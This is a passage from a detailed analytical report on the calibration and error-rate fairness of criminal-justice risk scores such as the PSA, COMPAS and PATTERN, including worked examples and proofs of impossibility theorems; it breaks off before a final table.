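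Singh and Castillo propose to resolve disagreements between models in the prisoner's favour by using the lowest score any model gives. On the 2019 releases, this rule labelled 28% of non-reoffenders as reoffenders, compared with 43% for the single models they had trained first. It also missed 31% of reoffenders, compared with 17% for the single models. They defend the rule with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, but accept that it reduces public safety.

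### How officials use scores

The most detailed recent evidence on how officials read scores comes from child protection, where the staff, procedures and predicted event differ from those in criminal justice. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided whether to investigate 207 reports of abuse or neglect. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years.

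The screen showed both the score, a relative measure, and the removal rate for that score, an absolute one, but the workers discussed only the score. They paid attention to very high and very low scores and dismissed those in the middle, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". Another team was undecided about a case, saw a score of 8, and thought it matched their own uncertainty. Fewer than 5% of children with scores below 9 were likely to be removed, and the rate was only 35% at the top score of 20.

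The workers assumed that a higher score meant a higher risk. They also expected a long family history or a child's death to raise the score. This fits the expectation behind monotonic calibration, but it doesn't support the idea that officials weigh probabilities against consequences.

When the score contradicted their judgment, the workers usually blamed the tool, for example for relying on old records and leaving out the current report. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score (16 in one case, 20 in the other). The procedure may partly explain this, since workers saw the score only after discussing the case and reaching a first view. The tool was also new, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them.

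Scores had more effect in a larger child-protection experiment. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave that group more services, but decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Racial disparities did not appear to widen. In both counties, the high scores were the ones that changed decisions. If judges respond in the same way, calibration errors near the top of the scale will cause the most harm.

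Studies mostly measure how closely judges follow a tool, which reveals little about what judges think a score means. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges who received the PSA in an experiment followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Judges would often have made the same decisions without seeing the recommendations.

The review also describes research on 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a good predictor of misconduct. The sample is small, but it suggests that judges combine the score with the rest of the file, some well and others badly. The same-meaning argument assumes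 that judges know only the score and the defendant's race, which is not true of judges who also use the file.

Judges may also use a score less over time. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses research by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing in Virginia, where judges changed their sentences when a risk tool was introduced but later relied on it less. They also continued to consider defendants' age, gender and race. This supports Pleiss and colleagues' warning that a calibrated score does not stop a judge from using race.

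Equal scores can also lead to unequal treatment even when no judge treats the races differently. Wang and colleagues summarize Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where the PSA seemed to widen the gap between white and Black defendants in pretrial release. Within each county, release rose by similar amounts for both groups. But judges in different counties applied the scores differently, and white defendants benefited more statewide.

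Some officials give a score more weight than the tool's users do. In Catalonia, according to press reports that Singh and Castillo cite, prison staff lowered several people's high RisCanvi ratings and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still cited the original scores when they opposed parole.

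## How recidivism scores in use measure up

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that developers and agencies rarely check predictive models for calibration, and check it within groups even less often. For recidivism scores, the main American evidence comes from studies of the PSA in Kentucky, COMPAS in Broward County, and PATTERN in the federal prisons. The results vary by tool, group and type of crime. All the studies compare scores with official records, and only for people who were free to reoffend.

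### Three ways to test a score

The simplest test plots the reoffending rate at each score for each group, with a confidence interval around each rate to show how far chance could have moved it. The intervals matter most at the ends of the scale, where there are few people. Suppose a study finds 22 people with the highest possible score:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People with this score | 12 | 10 |
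| Reoffended | 9 | 5 |
| Observed rate | 75% | 50% |
| 95% confidence interval | 47% to 91% | 24% to 76% |

A gap of 25 percentage points in samples of this size is weak evidence of a serious violation of group calibration. If the true rate were 60% in both groups, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. If two more white defendants had reoffended, the gap would have been five points.

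Testing many score values makes false alarms more likely. The PSA's raw score has 14 values. If a researcher tests each value separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, even if the score has perfect group calibration.

A regression uses all the scores at once, so it can detect smaller gaps. The usual version predicts reoffending from the score and then adds the group:

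log(P / (1 − P)) = a + bS + cG + dSG

Here P is the chance of reoffending, and G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the comparison group. If the score has group calibration, knowing the group adds nothing to the prediction once the score is known, so c and d should both be close to zero. If d is zero and c is negative, members of the group reoffend less often than the comparison group at the same score, so the score overstates their relative risk. If d is not zero, the gap in odds between the groups changes with the score.

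This equation assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with the score. If the true relationship is curved and the groups have different score distributions, c can differ from zero even for a score with perfect group calibration. The regression is also a poor test of monotonic calibration, because a straight line cannot show a dip between two scores.

A third approach summarizes miscalibration in one number. For a score that is meant to be a probability, the analyst averages the absolute differences between the score and the observed reoffending rate across bins. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) works out the trade-off in choosing the bins. Wide bins hide errors, because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out. Narrow bins hold fewer people, and once they are narrow enough to reveal the errors, the signal-to-noise ratio falls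 with the square root of the number of bins, so going from 10 bins to 40 halves it.

Ignoring the sign also makes the result too high on average, because chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) calls this "folding" and finds that it usually affects smaller subgroups more. Suppose a score is perfectly accurate and half the people in a bin reoffend. With 50 people in the bin, chance alone produces an average error of 5.6 percentage points. With 5,000 people, it produces 0.56 points. An auditor comparing the two figures would conclude that the score was ten times less accurate for the smaller group. The paper provides corrections that remove most of this bias with little or no loss of precision.

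### The Public Safety Assessment in Kentucky

In 2020, Wang and colleagues tested the PSA's New Criminal Activity score and two models they had built. They used Kentucky records of pretrial interviews from July 2009 to June 2018. The state switched from its own tool to the PSA in 2013, and Wang and colleagues warn that changes in assessment policy may have made the data less consistent. Arnold Ventures, the PSA's developer, paid for part of the study.

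Wang and colleagues judged calibration from charts. Below 10 points, the raw score approximately satisfied both group calibration and monotonic calibration for Black and white defendants and for men and women. At higher scores it did not. They suggest this may be due to chance, because few people had scores such as 12 or 13.

The scaled version, which runs from 1 to 6, passed both tests but predicted slightly less well. It could have passed whether the raw score's failures were noise or real, because the PSA's conversion table gives a 6 to everyone with 9 points or more. Merging these sparse scores into one larger class reduces noise, but it would also hide a real difference, such as people with 12 points reoffending less often than people with 11. Kentucky's judges saw the raw total, so whether the failures were real matters to the few defendants at the top of the scale.

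Both new models passed the test for Black and white defendants and for both sexes. One, an Explainable Boosting Machine, adds up a separate curve for each feature, such as age or number of prior arrests. The other, RiskSLIM, produces a short table of points. Its Kentucky version gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five, so it has only four possible scores. Each score therefore covers many people, which reduces the effect of chance and makes the test easier to pass than for a score with 14 values.

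None of the three scores did as well for the "Other" racial group, which combined everyone the state had not recorded as Caucasian or African-American and made up 2.49% of the sample. The raw PSA score and both models failed the calibration tests for this group, and their AUCs were lowest there too:

| Score | African-American | Caucasian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA, raw | 0.692 | 0.713 | 0.653 |
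| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.696 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.705 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

For each score, the highest and lowest AUCs differed by at least twice as much as the AUCs for Black and white defendants. The group's small size or its makeup could explain the calibration failures. It combines Asian and Indian defendants with all remaining defendants, and a score might overstate risk for some of them and understate it for others. Wang and colleagues found the result hard to interpret because the race data were coarse.

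### COMPAS and the federal probation score

Chouldechova plotted the reoffending rate at each COMPAS decile score in Broward County, with 95% confidence intervals, and concluded that the scores are approximately group-calibrated by race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reached the same conclusion with a logistic regression in their reply to ProPublica.

Both results come from ProPublica's data, which include too many reoffenders. The comparison between races still holds if the extra reoffenders raised both groups' rates by about the same amount.

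COMPAS was much less well calibrated by sex, overstating women's risk relative to men's. Federal probation officers use another tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), to decide how closely to supervise people and which services to offer them. According to Chouldechova, early studies of the PCRA found evidence of predictive bias by sex but not by race. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp reported in 2016 that it also overestimated women's chance of arrest. This error may do less harm in probation than in bail or sentencing, because a high PCRA score can bring help as well as restrictions.

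### PATTERN in the federal prisons

The most detailed official test of a score in use is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It followed 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The tool, known as PATTERN, has separate scales for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending. General reoffending means any new arrest, apart from most traffic offences, or any return to federal custody within three years. By this measure, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women reoffended.

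The review used the regression test, with white people of the same sex as the comparison group. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, in the chance of reoffending between each group and white people with the same score. A negative number means PATTERN overstates the group's risk relative to white people. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

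| Group | General, men | General, women | Violent, men | Violent, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9* | −2.1* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4* | +2.2* |

PATTERN therefore lacks group calibration by race. Its general recidivism scales overstate Black people's risk, while its violent recidivism scales understate it.

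Among men with the same score, the odds of general reoffending were 0.71 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.96 times as high for Native American men as for white men. At a score where half of the white men reoffend, these ratios imply that about 42% of Black men and 66% of Native American men do.

A curved relationship between score and risk could explain some of these gaps, but not all. Black and Native American men had similar average scores on the general scale (42.8 and 45.6) and a similar spread, so a curve that the regression missed would have shifted both results in much the same direction, but the results have opposite signs.

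Among women, the problem is visible without a regression. Black and white women had almost the same average general score (20.5 and 20.3), but 26.6% of the Black women reoffended, compared with 34.2% of the white women.

These errors affect how long people stay in prison. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days in programmes, and those who stay in PATTERN's minimum or low risk categories earn another five. The general scale placed 59.1% of Black men and 38.0% of white men in the medium and high categories. In those categories, 66% of the Black men and 72% of the white men reoffended.

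PATTERN did better at ranking people. Its AUCs for the whole sample ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, and the National Institute of Justice found meaningful differences in reoffending between the risk levels. This is evidence that risk generally rises with the score, but comparing four levels cannot show whether it rises at every step on a scale that runs from −22 to 109 for men.

Some of the figures for the smallest groups are based on too few cases to mean much. Only one of the 96 Asian women was arrested for a violent offence. PATTERN had classed her as lower risk, so its false negative rate for violent crime among Asian women was 100%.

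The racial gaps on the general scales also appeared in earlier versions of the tool, and for Black women the gap grew from 6.9 points in the previous year's group to 7.9. The Department of Justice had already moved the cut-offs between risk levels, which reduced the racial difference in who counts as low risk, but the gaps at each score remained.

Progress since then has been slow. According to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, the latest version of PATTERN was still 1.3, which the department introduced in May 2022. In January 2026, the newest PATTERN review on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' official list, *AG Reports on FSA*, was still the one from August 2024. The department's separate duty to report to Congress each year on the First Step Act expired in 2025, and GAO recommended that Congress consider extending it.

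### Indigenous prisoners and *Ewert v. Canada*

Canada's Supreme Court has considered what a prison service must do when nobody knows whether its scores are valid for a particular group. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man in federal prison, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, arguing that nobody had shown they were valid for Indigenous people.

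In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. The service had known for years of concerns that its risk assessment tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but had kept using them without research to resolve those concerns. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and did not find that the tools actually misjudged Indigenous prisoners, so the ruling does not show which way the scores err.

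One worry in the Canadian case was that the tools might overstate Indigenous people's risk. PATTERN's general scales understate the risk for Native Americans. Of the Native American men classed as minimum or low risk on the general scale, 53% reoffended within three years, compared with 26% of white men in the same categories. PATTERN also ranked Native American men less accurately, with an AUC of 0.734 against 0.799 for white men. These results do not transfer to Canada, where the tools, the laws and the people differ, but they show that an agency cannot assume whether a tool overstates or understates a group's risk before measuring it.

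### A test of four new models

In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) trained four models on data the National Institute of Justice released for a forecasting competition. These models are not in use, and unlike most recidivism scores that are, they had race as an input. Joshi tested each model against many fairness criteria, including group calibration between Black and white people.

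The calibration test divides the predicted probabilities into ten bins. In each bin, it multiplies the number of white people by the share of Black people who did not reoffend, which gives the number of white non-reoffenders expected if both groups had the same rate. It squares the difference between this number and the actual number of white non-reoffenders, divides by the actual number, and sums the results over all ten bins. For example, if 500 of 1,000 white people in a bin do not reoffend and 46% of Black people in it do not, the bin contributes (460 − 500)² / 500, or 3.2.

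| Model | Test statistic | p-value | Group calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47.70 | Below 0.001 | Rejected |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 61.68 | Below 0.001 | Rejected |
| Random forest | 44.56 | Below 0.001 | Rejected |
| Gradient boosting | 15.06 | 0.089 | Not rejected |

The test wrongly treats the white count as fixed, although it also varies by chance, and uses the wrong amount of random variation for this kind of count. If both groups have the same true rate of non-reoffending, p, a bin contributes (1 − p)(1 + w/b) to the test statistic on average, where w and b are the numbers of white and Black people in the bin, but the test assumes an average of about 0.9 for every bin.

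Joshi's tables include 10,949 white and 14,801 Black people. If every bin had that racial mix, a high-risk bin where 20% do not reoffend would contribute 1.39 to the test statistic by chance, and a low-risk bin where 80% do not reoffend would contribute 0.35. The test therefore finds violations too often among high-risk people and not often enough among low-risk people.

The three rejections probably hold despite this objection. If every bin has the same mix, chance could inflate the statistic by a factor of at most 1.74. Dividing the smallest of the three, 44.56, by 1.74 gives 25.6, which is above the usual cut-off of 18.3 for ten bins. The pass for gradient boosting is weaker evidence, because the test could have missed a gap among low-risk people.

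The sample size is also unclear. Joshi reports 250,000 records, but the tables comparing predictions add up to 25,750 people. The calibration test doesn't show the size or direction of a gap. With thousands of people in each group, a gap too small to affect any decision can be statistically significant.

### Arrests and crimes

A score can match arrest rates perfectly and still misstate rates of crime. Suppose that 30% of both Black and white people with a certain score are arrested again, so the score has group calibration for arrests. Suppose also that police arrest 50% of the white people who commit a new crime, 60% of the Black people who do, and no one who is innocent. Then 60% of the white people with this score commit a new crime, compared with 50% of the Black people. The score overstates Black people's risk relative to white people's, and comparing scores with arrests could not reveal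 this.

Uneven policing would also change what PATTERN's results mean. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the general scales overstate Black people's relative risk by more than the measured gaps of 6.6 and 7.9 points, and the violent scales understate it by less than measured, or even overstate it. If police are also more likely to arrest Native Americans, part of the 12.5-point gap for Native American men reflects policing. Arrests for violence may depend less on where police patrol than drug arrests do, because victims often report violent crimes, but they still depend on whether police identify a suspect.

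*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* tries to isolate the effect of race in ProPublica's COMPAS data. It compares Black defendants with all others in three ways:

- Weighting gives more weight to people of a kind that is scarce in their group, so that the two groups have similar ages, criminal records and other recorded characteristics.
- Matching discards people who have no close counterpart in the other group.
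- A causal forest, a machine-learning method, repeatedly splits the data into sets of similar people and compares Black defendants with the others in each set.

Black defendants came out 12% to 19% higher than similar people of other races, depending on the method. For Hispanic defendants, the difference was 5% to 9%. The paper describes the result in one place as a difference in risk scores and in another as a difference in recidivism rates. The first would mean that COMPAS rates similar people differently by race, and the second that similar people of different races have different records of reoffending.

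Neither quantity directly measures the gap between arrests and crimes. To attribute a difference in recorded reoffending to the police, one must assume that people with the same recorded characteristics commit new crimes at the same rate. Any unrecorded difference between them, such as in employment or housing, could produce the same result.

Matching defendants on prior arrests creates a second difficulty. If police arrest Black people more readily, a Black defendant with three prior arrests has probably committed fewer crimes than a white defendant with three. Matching them then compares people with different past conduct, which could make the estimate too low. The paper says that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. Without an outside measure of crime, the COMPAS data cannot show how far arrests misstate crimes committed.

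Other researchers share this doubt about the outcome. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) examines whether COMPAS predicts a new arrest better than it predicts being under 25. It treats arrest as the legitimate target but calls that choice debatable.

Counting convictions instead of arrests partly corrects for uneven policing. It excludes arrests that do not lead to a conviction, but courts can only convict people whom the police have caught, so conviction records still reflect much of that unevenness. Wang and colleagues used convictions in Kentucky, and in September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a measure of reconviction for people leaving federal prison.

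### People whose outcomes are missing

When a court detains a defendant, no one can learn whether that person would have reoffended, so the outcome is unknown, not 0. Studies of calibration can therefore measure reoffending rates only among released defendants, whom judges do not choose at random.

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants have a score of 8. In each group, half have a 40% chance of reoffending and half have an 80% chance, so 60% of each group would reoffend if released. Judges can tell the two halves apart from the case files. They release all the white defendants but only the lower-risk half of the Black defendants. Researchers studying the released defendants would find that 60% of the white defendants and 40% of the Black defendants reoffended. They would conclude that the score overstates Black defendants' risk, even though the score satisfies group calibration. A different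 pattern of release could hide a real violation of group calibration.

Researchers can put limits on this error. If a court detained 20% of the people with some score, and half of those it released reoffended, the rate for everyone with that score lies between 40%, if none of the detained people would have reoffended, and 60%, if all of them would have. This 20-point range is wider than any of the racial gaps in PATTERN. Such ranges are widest at high scores, where courts detain the largest share of people.

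Detention also shortens the time in which people can reoffend. In Kentucky, Wang and colleagues started the two-year clock at the charge, or at release for people who went to prison for that charge. The average case took 109 days to reach trial. A defendant who spent those 109 days in jail and was then acquitted would have had 15% less time free during the two years than one released on the first day.

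PATTERN has less of this problem because most federal prisoners eventually leave. The review still left out people whom another authority was waiting to take into custody, as well as 2,424 others whose records lacked the information needed to compute a score. Most of those 2,424 had entered prison before September 2006.

Supervision after release can also distort the outcome. PATTERN's general measure counts any return to federal custody, so a person under close supervision has more chances to count as a reoffender than an unsupervised person. Supervision may prevent some crimes, too. If officials supervise people with high scores more closely, the score influences the outcome later used to test it.

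The people in the 2024 review had left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020. The next group, released between October 2019 and September 2020, includes the first people whose scores could have affected when they got out. The pandemic and the unrest of 2020 may also have changed how often police made arrests, so a change in PATTERN's measured calibration for that group could have several causes.

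## Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

A group-calibrated score usually has unequal error rates when the groups' base rates differ. In the four-score example, people with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 reoffend at rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in both groups, but the base rate is 0.4 in group A and 0.6 in group B.

Suppose a court classes everyone with a score of 3 or more as high risk. This class contains 100 of the 600 non-reoffenders in group A, a false positive rate of 16.7%, and 200 of the 400 in group B, a rate of 50%. The false negative rates run the other way. The court misses 50% of the reoffenders in group A and 16.7% of those in group B. The other thresholds give the same pattern:

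| Threshold | False positive rate: A | False positive rate: B | False negative rate: A | False negative rate: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.7% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 46.7% |

The court applies one threshold to everyone, and each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. The error rates still differ because most of group B has a score of 3 or 4, and between 20% and 40% of people with those scores do not reoffend. People who score 3 or 4 and do not reoffend make up half of all non-reoffenders in group B but only a sixth of those in group A.

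### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova proved that predictive parity and equal error rates cannot normally hold together when base rates differ. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. Let a group have N members and a base rate of p, and write FPR, FNR and PPV for its false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value. The high-risk class then contains Np(1 − FNR) reoffenders and N(1 − p)FPR non-reoffenders. A share PPV of the class reoffends and a share 1 − PPV does not, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV non-reoffenders for every reoffender:

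N(1 − p) × FPR = Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by N(1 − p) gives the identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

It holds for any group and any classification with at least one true positive. At a threshold of 3, the example gives:

| Group | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | Product | FPR counted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 100/600 = 0.167 |
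| B | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.5 | 200/400 = 0.5 |

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of their base-rate odds, p/(1 − p). Here that ratio is 1.5/0.667, or 2.25. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives the only exceptions: a classification that classes no reoffenders as high risk, or one that classes no non-reoffenders as high risk.

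The identity also breaks down the gap that ProPublica found. In its Broward County counts, the false positive rate of COMPAS at a threshold of 5 was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. That ratio is the product of 1.63 from Black defendants' higher base rate, 0.85 from their slightly higher predictive value, and 1.38 from their lower false negative rate. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the ratio would still have been 1.63. The factors 1.63 and 0.85 are approximate because the data contain too many reoffenders.

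Chouldechova then calculates how unequal error rates affect penalties under a simple rule that gives the maximum penalty to everyone classed as high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty is higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The gap equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the penalties were 18 months and 6 months, the COMPAS difference of 21 percentage points would make the average penalty about two and a half months longer for Black defendants in this group.

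This theorem concerns predictive parity, which group calibration does not guarantee, so it leaves open whether a group-calibrated score can have equal error rates at some threshold. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that this is sometimes possible and gives the exact conditions. Ruling it out requires either a stronger criterion than equal error rates at one threshold or further assumptions about the scores.

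### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show that a score can have both group well-calibration and class balance only when the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. Their result applies to the whole score, not to a classification based on it.

The proof uses only averages:

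1. Take a group with base rate p. Under group well-calibration, the share who reoffend among members with score s is s. Averaged over all members, the score therefore equals p.
2. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of non-reoffenders. The average over the whole group is px + (1 − p)y, so px + (1 − p)y = p.
3. Under class balance, x and y are the same in every group. Rearranged, the equation is y = p(1 − x + y), and it must hold for each group's base rate.
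4. If two groups have different base rates, subtracting one equation from the other leaves 1 − x + y = 0. Then y = 0, and so x = 1.
5. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so an average of 0 means that every non-reoffender has a score of 0, and an average of 1 means that every reoffender has a score of 1.

If the base rates are equal, step 4 fails because both groups give the same equation. An agency could then satisfy both conditions by scoring everyone at the base rate, although those scores would be useless for telling people apart.

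The four-score example, with its scores converted to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, has neither equal base rates nor perfect prediction, so class balance has to fail:

| Group | Average score of reoffenders | Average score of non-reoffenders | px + (1 − p)y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.4 × 0.500 + 0.6 × 0.333 = 0.4 |
| B | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.500 = 0.6 |

Non-reoffenders in group B have the same average score as reoffenders in group A.

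The theorem makes no assumption about how the scores were produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to risk estimates made by people. After step 1, the proof needs only the average score in each group, so it doesn't use the full strength of group well-calibration. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that equalized odds also conflicts with a weaker condition on these averages.

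### How large the imbalance must be

An exact impossibility would matter little if a tiny violation were enough to escape it. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that it is not: a score that nearly satisfies all the conditions must nearly predict perfectly, or the base rates must be nearly equal. Matsui Smola and Smola give an exact formula from which one can read off the size of the violation. For two groups with group well-calibration, it reads

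(p_B − p_A) × (1 − x_A + y_A) = p_B × D₁ + (1 − p_B) × D₀.

Here x_A and y_A are the two class averages in group A. D₁ is how much higher reoffenders score on average in group B than in group A, and D₀ is the same difference for non-reoffenders. The right-hand side is a weighted average of D₁ and D₀. In the example, both sides equal 0.167.

In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, the base rates are 39% and 51%. If a well-calibrated score averages 0.45 for reoffenders and 0.35 for non-reoffenders in the group with the lower rate, the imbalances must average 0.12 × (1 − 0.10), or about 11 percentage points. If those two average scores were 50 points apart instead of 10, the imbalances would average 6 points. Better prediction reduces the imbalances, but with a score of ordinary accuracy they are nearly as large as the difference in base rates.

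### What happens when scores are not probabilities

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem requires scores that are probabilities. With group calibration alone, class balance is possible. Suppose the agency again relabels the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 1, 4 and 2. Group A's 400 reoffenders now have an average score of

(80 × 3 + 120 × 1 + 120 × 4 + 80 × 2) / 400 = 2.5.

The same calculation gives 1,500/600 for group A's non-reoffenders, 1,500/600 for group B's reoffenders, and 1,000/400 for group B's non-reoffenders, so all four averages are 2.5. The score has group calibration and class balance even though the base rates differ and prediction is far from perfect. This counterexample is an original calculation, not a published result, but anyone can check it from the numbers of people and reoffenders at each score.

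The relabelled score still lacks equalized odds:

| Threshold on the new scale | False positive rate: A | False positive rate: B | False negative rate: A | False negative rate: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 13.3% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

On a scale from 1 to 4, the average score of non-reoffenders is 1 plus the sum of the false positive rates at thresholds of 2, 3 and 4. For non-reoffenders, class balance requires only that this sum be the same in both groups. It is 1.5 in each, because group A's higher rate at a threshold of 3 cancels group B's higher rate at a threshold of 4.

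With the original labels, group B has the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate at every threshold. Each step up the scale therefore adds more to the average score of group B's reoffenders than to that of group A's, and the same is true for non-reoffenders, so the differences don't cancel. Class balance would still fail if the agency replaced 1, 2, 3 and 4 with any other increasing numbers. In this example, then, class balance is compatible with group calibration but not with monotonic calibration.

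A stricter condition than class balance conflicts with group calibration whatever the labels are. It requires reoffenders to have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and non-reoffenders too, which amounts to equalized odds at every threshold. In any group,

odds of reoffending at score s = p/(1 − p) × (share of reoffenders with score s) / (share of non-reoffenders with score s).

If people who reoffend have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do people who don't, then the groups' odds of reoffending at a given score differ only because their base rates differ. With base rates of 0.4 in group A and 0.6 in group B, the odds at every score are 2.25 times as high in group B. At a score where 40% of group A reoffend, for example, 60% of group B do. Group calibration requires the odds at each score to be equal across groups. Multiplying by 2.25 leaves odds unchanged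 only if they are zero or infinite, which means that nobody with the score reoffends or everybody does.

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) applies this result to the COMPAS dispute. Both sides' definitions of fairness could hold only if recidivism and scores did not differ by race, or if some group never had one of the outcomes, for example if no white defendant were ever rearrested. Matsui Smola and Smola add that if the base rates differ and both groups contain reoffenders and non-reoffenders, only a score that predicts perfectly meets both definitions.

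### Camp's theorem

Exactly equal error rates at every threshold are a strict requirement, and a court uses only one or two thresholds. But Camp proved in 2025 that a calibrated score has unequal error rates between groups at every threshold if it meets a condition that many real scores seem to meet. Under that condition, the false positive rates themselves differ.

The condition is the monotone likelihood ratio property. The ratio at each score is the share of group B with that score divided by the share of group A with it. The property holds if this ratio never falls as the score increases, or if it never rises. In the original four-score example, the ratios are 0.25, 0.67, 1.5 and 4, so the property holds. It would fail if most of group B had very low or very high scores and most of group A had middling ones, because the ratio would fall and then rise.

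Suppose that the property holds, that the score meets Camp's version of monotonic calibration (group calibration with a reoffending rate that rises with the score), and that group B has the higher base rate. Then at any threshold that is not trivially high or low:

- A larger share of group B than of group A counts as high risk.
- Group B has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.
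- Group B's positive predictive value is at least as high as group A's, and its negative predictive value is no higher.

The predictive values can be equal only if the ratio, or the reoffending rate, is constant on the relevant side of the threshold. Camp's conditions therefore usually rule out exact predictive parity as well as equal error rates. The COMPAS figures are consistent with this, since Black defendants reoffended at a higher rate in both the high-risk and low-risk classes.

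Here is a sketch of the proof for error rates:

1. Let a(s) and b(s) be the shares of groups A and B with score s, and c(s) the reoffending rate at that score, which group calibration makes the same in both groups.
2. Among group B's non-reoffenders, the share with score s is b(s)(1 − c(s))/(1 − p_B). Dividing this by the same expression for group A cancels 1 − c(s) and leaves b(s)/a(s) times a constant. If b(s)/a(s) rises with the score, so does the ratio among non-reoffenders.
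3. The shares add up to 1 in each group, so the ratio among non-reoffenders starts below 1 and ends above 1. If it is above 1 at the threshold, every score from there up is more common among group B's non-reoffenders. If it is below 1, every lower score is less common among them. Either way, more of them are at or above the threshold, so group B has the higher false positive rate.
4. The same steps for reoffenders, with c(s) in place of 1 − c(s), show that more of group B's reoffenders are at or above the threshold, so group B has the lower false negative rate.
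5. Because c(s) rises with the score, the group with more high scores is also the group with the higher base rate.

Steps 1 to 4 need only group calibration and the ratio property. Step 5 uses monotonic calibration to determine which group has the higher false positive rate. If the agency reversed the four scores, so that a 4 meant the lowest risk, the error rates would still differ. But at a threshold of 3, the false positive rate would be 83.3% in group A and 50% in group B, even though group B has the higher base rate.

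### Lower bounds and the COMPAS check

Camp also proved a minimum size for the gaps. At least one of these must be true:

- FNR_A / FNR_B ≥ p_B / p_A
- FPR_B / FPR_A ≥ (1 − p_A) / (1 − p_B)

If the threshold falls where scores are already more common in group B than in group A, group B has at least as many false positives per 1,000 members as group A. It also has fewer non-reoffenders per 1,000 members to divide them by, so its false positive rate must be at least (1 − p_A)/(1 − p_B) times group A's. If the threshold falls lower, the same reasoning applies to missed reoffenders and false negative rates, with the groups reversed.

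With base rates of 0.4 and 0.6, both bounds are 1.5. According to Camp, some software for auditing models uses 0.8 to 1.25 as the acceptable range for such ratios. At these base rates, no threshold on a score that met Camp's conditions could pass such a test.

Camp checked the conditions on ProPublica's data. COMPAS approximately met Camp's version of monotonic calibration, and the ratio of Black to white defendants rose along the decile scale. At a threshold of 5, both bounds held, as did matching bounds for the shares classed as high and low risk. The Broward counts give these figures:

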